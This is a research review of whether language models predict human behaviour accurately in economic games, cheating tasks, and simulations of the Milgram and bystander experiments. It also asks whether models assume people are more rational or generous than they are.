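People also overestimate how much others will give. *Humans expect generosity* describes experiments in which participants guessed how much a dictator would give. The most common guess was an even split, about 60% guessed 4 or more out of 10, and only 10–15% guessed that the dictator would give nothing. GPT-4's average of 42.4% would have been an ordinary guess. A model might therefore pick up some optimism from human writing, before any post-training. But participants rarely guessed more than half, so this optimism does not explain why GPT-4 predicts that many people will give everything.

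### Are newer models still too generous?

For *BehaviorBench*, Huang and colleagues tested 20 models, the newest from July 2026. Their human data come from MobLab, an online platform for economic games with players in more than 50 countries. To get the results they break down by game, they gave each model the rules, with the introduction "You are a player who is playing an economics game", and asked how it would like to divide $100. They treat the pooled answers as a simulation of the human players, but they did not tell the models about those players or ask for a prediction.

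The score is the Wasserstein distance between the models' choices and people's, on a scale where 100 is the full range of choices. In the dictator game, all nine Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models scored exactly 25.8. This suggests that they all gave the same answer every time, probably $50. That can't be confirmed from the score, which doesn't show whether a model gave too much or too little. For example, if half the people give nothing and half give $50, a model that always gives $50 and a model that always gives nothing are both 25 points away.

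An earlier paper, *General Social Agents* (2025), found similarly uniform model choices in six games in which the dictator chose between two fixed divisions. People split fairly evenly between the options in all but one game, where one option was worse for both players. The untuned model chose the right-hand option in nearly every game.

In the public goods game in *BehaviorBench*, the distances for the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models range from 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash, with Claude Opus 5 at 37.2. These distances show how much the models differ from people, but not whether the models contributed too much or too little.

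The prisoner's dilemma is an exception, because with only two options the distance is the difference between two cooperation rates. All three Claude models scored 57.0. They could have been below the human rate only if at least 57% of people had cooperated, but Xie et al. (2024) put that rate at 45.12% using data from the same platform. The Claude models must therefore have cooperated more than people did, and their score fits cooperating every time, against 43% for the people in this sample. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.0, which is what a model that never cooperated would score. A cooperation rate of 86% would also fit, but zero is likelier because three other models scored within a point of the same figure. So whether a model cooperates more or less than people probably depends on the model.

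#### Asking for the distribution directly

Huang and colleagues also ran the test that bears on forecasting. They asked each model a single question about the population and had it write out the whole distribution of choices. The results, averaged over nine roles in seven games, are very different:

| Model | Distance when playing | Distance when forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
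| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

A fresh sample of people would differ from the original one by about 2.0, so even the best forecast could be improved. The general-purpose models in the table are three to four times closer to the human distribution when they describe it than when they play, so judging their knowledge of people by their play would badly underestimate it. Centaur-70B is closer when it plays, presumably because its extra training was on individual responses from experiments rather than summaries of how groups behave.

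These distances also limit how biased the forecasts can be, because the distance between two distributions is at least as large as the difference between their averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts of the average choice were therefore off by at most 5.4 points in a typical game, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by at most 6.5. An error of 12 points, like GPT-4's, would be unusually large for either model.

Huang and colleagues' results make a large general bias in the newer models unlikely, but those models could still forecast too much generosity in the dictator game. The paper reports the forecasts only as an average over seven games. These include a number-guessing contest and a gamble about a hidden bomb, and good forecasts for those could hide a bad one for giving.

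*OptimismBench* (2026) tests whether models systematically favour good outcomes over bad ones in probability judgements generally, not in forecasts of giving. Of the 16 models tested, 14 did. The exceptions were Anthropic's larger models, Opus and Sonnet, which leaned towards pessimism, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 was optimistic. Nobody has shown that these tendencies carry over to forecasts of giving. If they do, an optimistic bias would be common but would depend on the developer.

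#### Predicting one person's choice

*BehaviorBench* also includes two tests that provide information about a particular player. In one, the model is given a person's moves in other games and must predict their first move in a new one. The nine commercial models' predictions of dictator-game gifts were off by 19 to 25 points on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most accurate of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, mispredicted 44% of players. Always answering "defect" would have done about as well, since roughly 45% of people cooperate.

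The models predicted more accurately when they saw the person's earlier rounds of the same game. Errors in the dictator game fell to between 9 and 14 points, and Claude Opus 5 mispredicted only 23% of moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of this improvement may not require insight, because a model can do fairly well by repeating what the person did last time.

### Cooperation in 121 games

Results from a single prisoner's dilemma may depend on its payoffs. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader human dataset. More than 500 visitors to a 2014 games festival in Barcelona played one-round games against random opponents, with payoffs that changed from game to game.

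Both players always earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. The experimenters varied the other two payoffs. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator earned *S* points, from 0 to 10, and the defector earned *T* points, from 5 to 15. With 11 values for each, there were 121 games. When *T* is above 10 and *S* is below 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *S* is above 5 and *T* is below 10, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

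Three small open-weight models played each game 20 times. The researchers compared their play with the visitors' play and with the Nash equilibrium, the outcome that standard game theory predicts, where neither player could earn more by changing only their own choice.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | 0.89 | 18 points |
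| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral-7B | 72.2% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 50.0% | 0.78 | 31 points |

The Nash equilibrium comes closest to the human average but has the largest typical error (the square root of the mean squared error across the games), because it predicts full cooperation or full defection in many games where people do some of each. Llama predicted individual games more accurately, although it cooperated 8 points less than people overall. GPT-4, in contrast, overestimated how much people give.

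Cera Palatsi and colleagues in effect used Llama's own choices as a forecast of what people would do. They told Llama it was "a helpful assistant", gave it no human character and asked it to choose an option, not to predict what people would choose. This works if the model's choices happen to be close to people's. But the three models' average cooperation ranged from 40% to 72%, so someone studying a new game would need to know beforehand which model to trust.

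The good match also depended on how the researchers prompted the model and filtered its answers. When they asked Llama for only its choice, without reasoning, its cooperation looked almost random. It showed the human pattern only after they had it compare the possible outcomes step by step and used Qwen to reject answers with logical mistakes. They chose the wording of both steps based on how much cooperation it produced in games where cooperation was the only sensible choice. This is a reasonable check on whether a model understands the rules, but people also cooperate most in those games, so the selection will have moved the models towards the human data there.

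#### Games that people have not yet played

The researchers then extended the ranges of *S* and *T* to 0–20 and had Llama play the 320 additional games. Llama generally cooperated when *S* was at least as large as *T*. It cooperated much less when *T* was larger than both *S* and 10.

These predictions sometimes differ from those of game theory. Suppose a lone cooperator earns 12 points and a lone defector earns 18. A player then earns more by cooperating when everyone else defects, and by defecting when everyone else cooperates. In equilibrium, about 47% of players cooperate. Llama's pattern implies a clearly lower rate, because 18 is larger than both 12 and 10.

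Cera Palatsi and colleagues preregistered an experiment with new games to test whether Llama had memorised the earlier human results, but they had no human results for the new games when they published. Memorisation is possible because the festival data had been public for years before Llama's release. Their argument against it is that the three models behaved so differently despite having similar training data. That is a fair point, but human results for the new games would be much better evidence.

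### When the game is repeated

People change how much they cooperate over time in response to other players, which gives models more chances to predict wrongly. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) had five small open-weight models play 100 rounds and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. The prompt described each model as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. Gao and Raffo, who are at a high school, ran each model only once per condition and did no statistical tests, but some of the differences are large enough to be clear without them.

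People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. This makes sense because there is less to gain from building trust with someone who is about to leave. Qwen cooperated in every round either way. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon's stayed above 87%. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%. Phi therefore poorly predicts both how often people cooperate with changing partners and how changing partners affects their cooperation.

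Qwen's result is especially odd because Cera Palatsi and colleagues had tested the same version. In their one-round games, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Gao and Raffo instead used a 100-round game, required the model to answer with a single letter, and gave it a human character in the prompt. Any of these differences might explain the result, and a cooperation rate for Qwen is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt that produced it.

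*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar failure in groups of simulated players. In prisoner's dilemma studies, people usually cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time. Every model either cooperated far more often than that or did not cooperate at all, and none matched human giving in the dictator game.

In repeated public goods games, people typically contribute a fair amount at first and less as the rounds go on. Ten of the eleven language models did not reproduce this decline. A simple simulated player did reproduce it, with its contributions falling from 48% of its money to 7%. That player contributes more when others do, based on a rule that economists published in 2001.

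## How accurately do models predict cheating, obedience and helping?

There is much less evidence on how well models predict cheating, obedience or helping than on how well they predict giving. No published study seems to have compared a model's estimate of the share of people who will lie in a die-roll, matrix or sender–receiver task with the actual share. The main evidence on obedience and helping comes from two simulations of famous experiments, both of which are weak tests.

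### How to test forecasts of cheating

Published die-roll experiments already provide the human data needed to test forecasts of cheating. A researcher could give a model the instructions from these experiments and ask what 1,000 people would report, much as Capraro and colleagues did for giving. It's better to ask for the reports than for the number of liars, because experimenters record the reports. In the Zurich experiment, for example, a six paid nothing, and about 167 of 1,000 honest people would report one. If a model forecast that 100 would, this would imply that 100/167, or 60%, of people are honest. The estimate for the real participants was 39%.

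A simulation would be harder to interpret. If the model made up both each participant's roll and the report, an excess of fives could mean that it predicted lying or that it writes "five" too often. The researcher would have to supply the rolls, as they would when the model makes its own choice.

A natural baseline is to predict the literature's average of about 50% liars for every experiment. A good model should beat this easily, because results differ so much between experiments. Discover Magazine's *AI Supports Dishonesty in Humans* describes a die-roll experiment in which 95% of people told the truth when they reported for themselves, so the baseline would be off by 45 points. The share of people who lie to the fullest extent also varies, with Protte and Mir Djawadi citing studies that found 2.5% and 3.5%, compared with about 20% in Zurich.

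One experiment would test whether a model can predict both the average amount of cheating and how it varies between people. Participants reported a random draw, knowing that a person or a machine might check the report and fine them if it was false. When the rules for checking were transparent, the type of checker made no significant difference. When the rules were ambiguous, people overstated their draws more to the machine. They also told it fewer partial lies, tending either to be honest or to claim the maximum.

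The best existing data on treatment effects come from a megastudy of honesty oaths, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024). Its 21,506 British and American participants played an online tax game for real money after taking one of 21 oaths or none. Ten oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath nearly halved evasion, so evasion without an oath must have been somewhat over 17%. A model would have to forecast that level and distinguish the ten oaths that worked from the eleven that had no clear effect.

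The oath data come with human forecasts for comparison. Experts and laypeople both failed to predict which oaths would work best, although the experts were more accurate. The results have been public since October 2024, so a current model may have memorised them. To avoid this, a researcher could use an older model or test new oaths on people.

Training a model on human data from similar experiments may not help much. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), by researchers at Oxford and Florence, tested this on two trials whose interventions ranged from informational nudges to cash payments. The researchers trained models on related trials and surveys, a small pilot sample from the trial itself, or both, but the models still did not reproduce how the interventions changed behaviour. Using the models' predictions to sharpen estimates from the human data improved precision no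 more than a regression on four items did. Vivalt got much better results by prompting recent models to predict the effects directly, and that method is probably more promising for the oaths.

### Predicting actions from messages

The closest evidence on dishonesty comes from messages that players wrote to each other before a game. Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, gave the same transcripts from three laboratory games to OpenAI's GPT-5 and to people they paid for accurate forecasts, and asked both to predict what the players would do next. GPT-5 was consistently more accurate than the people, and it did especially well when the players' interests were aligned and both could send messages. Almost all of its advantage came from correctly predicting cooperation. Neither GPT-5 nor the people were good at predicting defection.

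Players in such games often promise to cooperate, so defecting often means breaking a promise. The results suggest that GPT-5 is better than people at recognising promises that players will keep, but has little or no advantage in spotting those they will break. This inference is rough, because some players defect without having promised anything. A plausible explanation is that players who intend to break a promise have good reason to word it like a sincere one, which would leave little in the transcript for any forecaster to detect.

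GPT-5's advantage may also reflect less skill than it seems to. If people are too suspicious of each other, GPT-5 could beat them partly by being more trusting. Suppose that 70 of 100 players cooperate. A forecaster who predicts cooperation for everyone is 70% accurate without reading any messages, despite missing all 30 defectors. A more suspicious forecaster who correctly identifies 56 cooperators and 12 defectors is only 68% accurate. Ruling out this explanation would require knowing how often GPT-5 and people each expected a defector to cooperate.

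Models also seem to learn less than people do from watching someone play. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* used two repeated games. In one, an inspection game, one player can shirk and the other can check. In the second game, the best models predicted players' actions nearly as accurately as people did. But the models missed statistical patterns in players' actions, and their accuracy did not improve over repeated play. In *BehaviorBench*, by contrast, predictions improved once models had seen a player's earlier rounds, though perhaps partly because the models copied the last move.

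### The simulated Milgram experiment

In 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that 26 of 40 participants (65%) had obeyed an experimenter's orders to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the victim was an actor in another room who pounded on the wall and stopped answering questions at 300 volts. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated the experiment with a version of GPT-3, a model now several generations old, and 75 of their 100 simulated participants continued to the end.

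The simulation built up a written record of the experiment one step at a time. It began with an introduction that described the laboratory, the learner in his straps and the 30 switches. At each shock level, a program then did the following:

1. It added the voltage and what the learner did, such as choosing a wrong answer.
2. It added the participant's name, for example "Mr. Lopez", so that the model would continue with something he did, and kept the first sentence of the continuation.
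3. It had the model classify that sentence. Had Mr. Lopez ended the experiment, and if not, had he obeyed?
4. If he had disobeyed, it added one of the experimenter's four prods, from "please continue" to "you have no other choice, you must go on", and let the model write his next action.

A participant who still refused after all four prods had left the experiment. The participants differed only in their titles and surnames. The model was not choosing for itself, because the record was about Mr. Lopez. The 75% comes from counting the finished records, not from asking the model to estimate a rate.

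The simulated obedience rate is close to Milgram's 65%. Milgram's figure comes from only 40 participants and has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the two rates are compatible. The simulated participants also tended to refuse at the same point as the real ones, with a jump in refusals at 300 volts.

The record for Mr. Lopez is less convincing. According to the record, the learner makes no sound from 345 volts on, yet the model's sentences still mention his screams. At 405 volts, Mr. Lopez gives a final shock and flees the room. The program classifies this as obedience and moves on to 420 volts, where he refuses five times and the experiment ends. So the count of obedient participants depends partly on how the model classified some odd sentences.

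Repetition may also have raised the obedience rate. By 300 volts, a record contains about twenty nearly identical sentences in which the participant gives a shock, and Aher and colleagues note that models often repeat phrases from the prompt. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because then refusals would not have jumped when the learner began to protest.

#### Changing the scenario

GPT-3's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario about a study of which voices keep sleepy drivers awake. Whenever the driver drives dangerously, the participant has to press a button that briefly submerges the driver in water. After 20 submersions the driver pulls over and honks her horn, and after two more she falls silent. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants kept obeying after the driver stopped responding. Refusals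 jumped when the honking began and again when it stopped.

The new scenario makes it unlikely that the model was just reciting Milgram's text. But there are no human results for the driver experiment, so it is impossible to tell whether 75% is accurate. The scenario also has the same structure as Milgram's, with an insistent experimenter, a long series of punishments and a protest after the twentieth, so a model that had learned the moral of Milgram's experiment could have applied it to the driver.

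### Helping in an emergency

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published the classic bystander experiment in 1968. Students talked about college life over headphones until one of them, actually a recorded voice, seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% helped before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. Psychologists call this the diffusion of responsibility, because each person may expect someone else to act.

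*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reran the experiment with 26 simulated students, all based on Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-70B. The students had random personalities and spoke in turn. After one had a seizure, the others each chose a sequence of six actions from a fixed set.

| Group size, including the victim | People who helped | Plain agent | With imagined outcomes | Full agent |
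|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 3 | 62% | 96% | 62% | 69% |
| 6 | 31% | 100% | 38% | 31% |

The plain agent, which helped almost every time, is a program that gives the model a memory and has it plan and reflect. The full agent adds modules for emotions, for imagining how a situation might turn out, and for reflecting on itself and on others' thoughts. By itself, the module for imagining outcomes made helping fall steeply as the group grew.

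The full agent's rates are close to the human ones, but we can't infer much about Llama from them, because the plain agent used the same Llama and its rate was 100%. The lower rates came from the modules that Dong and colleagues built around Llama. They also knew the human results and could compare several versions of the agent against them. In another simulation, of a cognitive dissonance experiment, they reproduced the human results only after changing the prompts and giving the agents a system of values. Someone forecasting a new experiment would have no human results to guide such changes.

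In another experiment in the same paper, Llama's plain agents were less helpful than people, not more. Researchers asked housewives to let a group of people into their homes for two hours to list their household products. With no earlier contact, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days before. The plain agents agreed 3% and 8% of the time, and gave privacy and security as reasons for refusing. The full agents agreed 6% and 56% of the time, which exaggerates the effect of the earlier questions (50 percentage points instead of 31).

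In both experiments, the plain agents did what a sensible adviser would recommend. They helped someone having a seizure and kept strangers out of the house. That looks like normative bias, though two experiments with one model are weak evidence.

### Why famous experiments are poor tests

A model that has memorised Darley and Latané's results can reproduce the helping rates of 85%, 62% and 31% even if it can't predict how people would act in a different emergency. This problem affects any published experiment, but it is worse for famous ones because they appear in so many textbooks and articles. Many of them became famous because their results were surprising, so memorisation makes a model look most impressive on the cases that are hardest to predict.

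A model that has read about Milgram's obedience experiments many times may expect people to obey in any similar situation, including ones in which most people would refuse.

Simulated participants may also act on knowledge that real ones lacked. Milgram's participants did not know that the learner was an actor, but most accounts of the experiment mention it, so the model's training data probably does too. When Aher and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-4, to simulate people guessing the answers to general-knowledge questions, most of the simulated participants knew that aluminium melts at exactly 660°C.

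A better test would change a detail that should alter what people do, and then run the new version with people. In the bystander experiment, for instance, the students could learn that the other four listeners are in a different city and cannot reach the victim. If diffusion of responsibility explains the original result, many more than 31% should help, even though the group still has six members. A model that had only learned to associate larger groups with less help would predict little change.

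## Do models take people to be more rational, or more selfish, than they are?

Rationality is about how well a person pursues her goals, whether or not they are selfish. One standard of rationality is maximising expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the option with the highest total. The standard doesn't specify who should benefit. A donor who picks the option that will raise the most money on average for a food bank meets it as fully as an investor who picks the option that will earn her the most on average.

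Suppose 100 people each make two choices about a prize. They can keep it or give it to a food bank, and they can take a sure $40 or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble has the higher expected value, at $50. Here are an invented result and an invented forecast:

| | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the prize for themselves | 70 | 50 |
| Choose the gamble | 40 | 90 |

By this standard, the forecast overstates people's rationality by 50 points and understates their selfishness by 20. A model can make both errors at once, so we can infer little about one from evidence of the other.

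Expected value is also a demanding standard, since someone who needs $40 today can sensibly take the sure $40. People are more clearly irrational in their answers to two questions from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) put to language models. Most people who have been given $1,000 prefer another $500 for certain to a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people who have been given $2,000 prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who switches is responding to how the options are described rather than to the money.

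Some researchers also apply the word "rational" to groups. *Rationality Check!* (2025), a set of tests for language models, treats a model's inclination to cooperate as a sign of "collective rationality". In a prisoner's dilemma, however, an individually rational player who cares only about her own payoff would defect.

### Predicting choices between gambles

The main evidence that models overstate rationality comes from Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. The researchers gave the models three tasks:

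- predict which gamble one person would choose
- predict the percentage of people who would choose each gamble
- make the choice as a participant.

The third prompt simply asked which gamble "you" choose, so it could equally be read as asking for the model's own choice.

When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting one person's choice, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value. The correlation for people's actual choices was 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to the expected-value rule than to people, with whom they had a correlation of 0.61. GPT-4 Turbo showed the same pattern in all three tasks:

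| Task | Reasoning first? | Correlation with people | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict one person | No | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| | Yes | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Predict percentages | No | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| | Yes | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Choose as a participant | No | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | Yes | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Without written reasoning, the models' predictions followed expected value less closely than people's choices do. The difference was mostly noise, not a realistic view of human weakness. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's unreasoned predictions of what one person would choose. The best-fitting theory was a mixture in which the model usually took probabilities into account but sometimes ignored them completely. When it ignored them, it would treat a 5% chance of $100 like a 50% chance. People also misjudge small probabilities, but not in this way.

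The first task exaggerates how much the models overestimate people's rationality. When the models reasoned in writing, they gave the same answer every time in a trial run, so the researchers asked only once per problem, and each prediction amounted to 0% or 100%. If 65% of people choose the better gamble, naming that gamble is the best prediction for any one person, but as an estimate of the rate it is 35 percentage points too high. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how irrational people are would usually name the option with the higher expected value. The percentage task doesn't have this flaw, so it provides better evidence that GPT-4o's forecasts overstate rationality. Their correlation with expected value was lower there, at 0.85, but still far above the human figure.

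The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. All three described the choice as having "the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is a good reason to predict that people will pick the higher expected payoff. But the wording can't have fully determined the predictions. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason first and then make the same predictions for a monkey, the correlation with expected value fell from about 0.97 to 0.87. The correlation with people's actual choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63, so GPT-4o's predictions for a monkey matched those choices better than its predictions for men and women did.

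No one seems to have repeated these forecasts with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is *BehaviorBench*, whose games include a gamble and a number-guessing contest. The best model's forecasts there were 5.4 points from the human distribution on average, while GPT-4o's typical error on Liu and colleagues' percentage task was about 36 points. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newer models forecast people's mistakes better.

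### Inferring what people want from what they choose

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the models had to infer what a person likes from a choice she had already made, rather than predict her choice. The experiment used material from a 2017 psychology study in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular colour.

Psychologists model this inference by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most. In a standard version, the probability of choosing bag *j* is

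P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*U<sub>k</sub>*),

where *U<sub>j</sub>* is the total value of the candies in bag *j* and the sum runs over all the bags on offer. An observer can then reason backwards with Bayes' rule. Suppose half of people like black candies and value them at 3, the other half value them at 1, and everyone values every other candy at 1. Someone picks a single black candy over a bag of two others. The probability of that choice is 73% if she likes black and 27% if she doesn't, so the chance that she likes black rises from 50% to 73%. If she had turned down a bag of four, it would rise to 85%. If there had been only one bag, her choice would tell the observer nothing.

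People's rankings in the 2017 experiment had a correlation of 0.98 with a rational model of this kind. To get rankings from the language models, Liu and colleagues had them compare the 47 choices two at a time. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human one. In a version with electric shocks instead of candies, where the chooser wants as few shocks as possible, the correlation was 0.87. Without written reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks.

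Liu and colleagues conclude that models share people's expectation that others will act rationally. This is plausible, but the candy experiment supports it more directly than the gambling experiment does, because it compares models' inferences with people's. The gambling experiment compares models' predictions with people's choices, and nobody asked people to predict those choices. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a 2006 study which found that people do expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others really are. It is not known whether people would have overestimated rationality as much as GPT-4o did.

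### From gambles to moral conduct

Assuming that people are rational doesn't help much in predicting how someone will divide $10 in a dictator game, because the outcome is certain and the best division depends on what that person wants. A model that assumed people were both rational and selfish would predict gifts of zero, but GPT-4 overestimated giving. That assumption therefore can't explain both its error about gambles and its error about gifts.

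Assuming that people are rational could lead a model to forecast too much cheating or too little. Suppose a false report earns $10, there is a 20% chance of a check, and anyone caught loses the $10 and pays a $15 fine. Lying then has an expected value of 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = $5. A model would forecast that everyone lies if it assumed people maximise their own money, and that nobody lies if it assumed they value honesty at more than $5. Both forecasts treat people as rational, and both would probably be wrong, because groups in cheating experiments usually contain some liars and honest people.

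Liu and colleagues' conclusion may extend to moral conduct more broadly if models reproduce what people expect of each other, whether or not the expected conduct is rational. People overestimate how much dictators give, as GPT-4 did. People can also expect the same player to be both rational and kind, as *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports of people playing against language models.

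### Guessing how other players think

In some games, a player's best move depends on how many steps ahead the others think. In the number-guessing contest, for example, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average (or, in some versions, half) wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is about 22, and so on down to zero. Economists call the number of steps a player takes her level of reasoning.

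HSE University's press release *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says models play "too smart" in this contest and lose because they expect too much logic from people. In the underlying study, *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), five models played 16 versions of the contest, 50 times each. People had played the same versions in earlier experiments, and the models' guesses were mostly lower than theirs. When the winning number was half the average, for instance, students' guesses averaged 27.05, while the models' averages ranged from 2.00 to 20.42.

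But a low guess isn't a forecast that others will guess low. A player who expects an average of 27 should guess about 13.5, half of that. To find out whether a model overestimated its opponents, its guess has to be compared with the winning number, not with the human average. Here is that comparison for the four 18-player versions with known human averages:

| Opponents and fraction | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
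|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, ½ | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, ⅔ | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, ⅔ | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game-theory conference, ⅔ | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Nine of the 20 guesses are above the winning number, which suggests that in those cases the model underestimated people's sophistication. Only Llama consistently guessed far too low. Claude came within about a point of the winning number in two of the four games. So these results don't support a general claim that models overestimate how sophisticated people are.

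The guesses are harder to interpret because the prompt described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. Most of the guesses are clearly too low as simulations of students, but they are mixed evidence about what the models expected of students. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, the researchers warn against reading a model's decisions as direct predictions of human behaviour.

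The models weren't always too rational either. With two players and a fraction of two-thirds, the lower number always wins, so zero is never worse than any other guess. None of the models' explanations included this point, and their average guesses against first-year students were between 18.7 and 26.0.

#### Newer models and a less famous game

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the two-thirds contest and varied only the description of the opponents. Among the 21 models whose guesses clearly differed by opponent, the median guess was 20 against humans and zero against other AI models. A guess of 20 is the best reply to an average of 30, which is close to the economics students' 29.3 and somewhat below the other students' 36.7. The guesses therefore imply an estimate of people's sophistication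 that is roughly right or a little too high.

Kim interprets the different guesses as self-awareness, which is a much stronger claim than is needed to explain the data. For forecasting, the useful result is that the models could find the theoretical answer of zero without predicting that people would play it.

Models made the opposite mistake in a less famous game, the 11–20 game. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Requesting 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but a player who expects the other to request 20 should request 19, which pays 39. A player who expects 19 should request 18, and so on.

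People playing the game typically request 17, which takes three steps of reasoning. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2024) had eight models play it 1,000 times each. All the advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly requested 19 or 20, which takes one step or none. Changing the language of the prompt or assigning the model a role changed the results, although the rules stayed the same.

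Memorisation may explain why the same generation of models looked sophisticated in one game and naive in the other. Gao and colleagues found that the models could recite the instructions of classic games of this kind, but not those of the 11–20 game. *General Social Agents* also points out that the 11–20 game has no equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed request, so models have no single textbook answer, like zero, to repeat.

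There are now much better data for testing this. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses 1,480 variants of the 11–20 game, with 4,172 human choices. A model is unlikely to have memorised many of those. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) separates a model's predictions about its opponents from how well it responds to them. It tells the model how many steps its opponents reason, so a poor move can't result from a wrong prediction about them.

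Playing close to the theoretical solution is also different from predicting an opponent. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), six models played rock-paper-scissors against programs with simple, predictable habits. Against one program, people finished 24.7 points ahead on average and the models 15.6 points behind. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did worst.

### Why would forecasts be both too rational and too generous?

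Normative bias could explain both errors, though GPT-4's forecasts for the dictator game count against it. A sensible adviser would recommend the gamble with the higher expected value and would probably approve of sharing money, so a model that predicts recommended conduct will overstate how often people do either. Such a model should forecast too many even splits in the dictator game, but GPT-4 forecast too few.

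Unrepresentative training text is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and articles, which leaves models with a flattering record of human thinking. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that models retrieve the theoretical solutions of famous games from textbooks. This fits the low guesses in the number-guessing contest but not the results for giving and cooperation, where the textbook solutions are to give nothing and to defect. Teo's review of earlier studies includes one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Training text could still distort forecasts in another way, because people write more about a stranger who gives away everything than about one who keeps $10, but no one has shown that this affects forecasts.

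The effect of reasoning before answering has the strongest evidence, at least for gambles. The same GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with expected value when it answered directly and 0.94 when it reasoned first. A likely reason is that a model reasoning in writing calculates which gamble is worth more and predicts that people will choose it, even though most people don't do the calculation.

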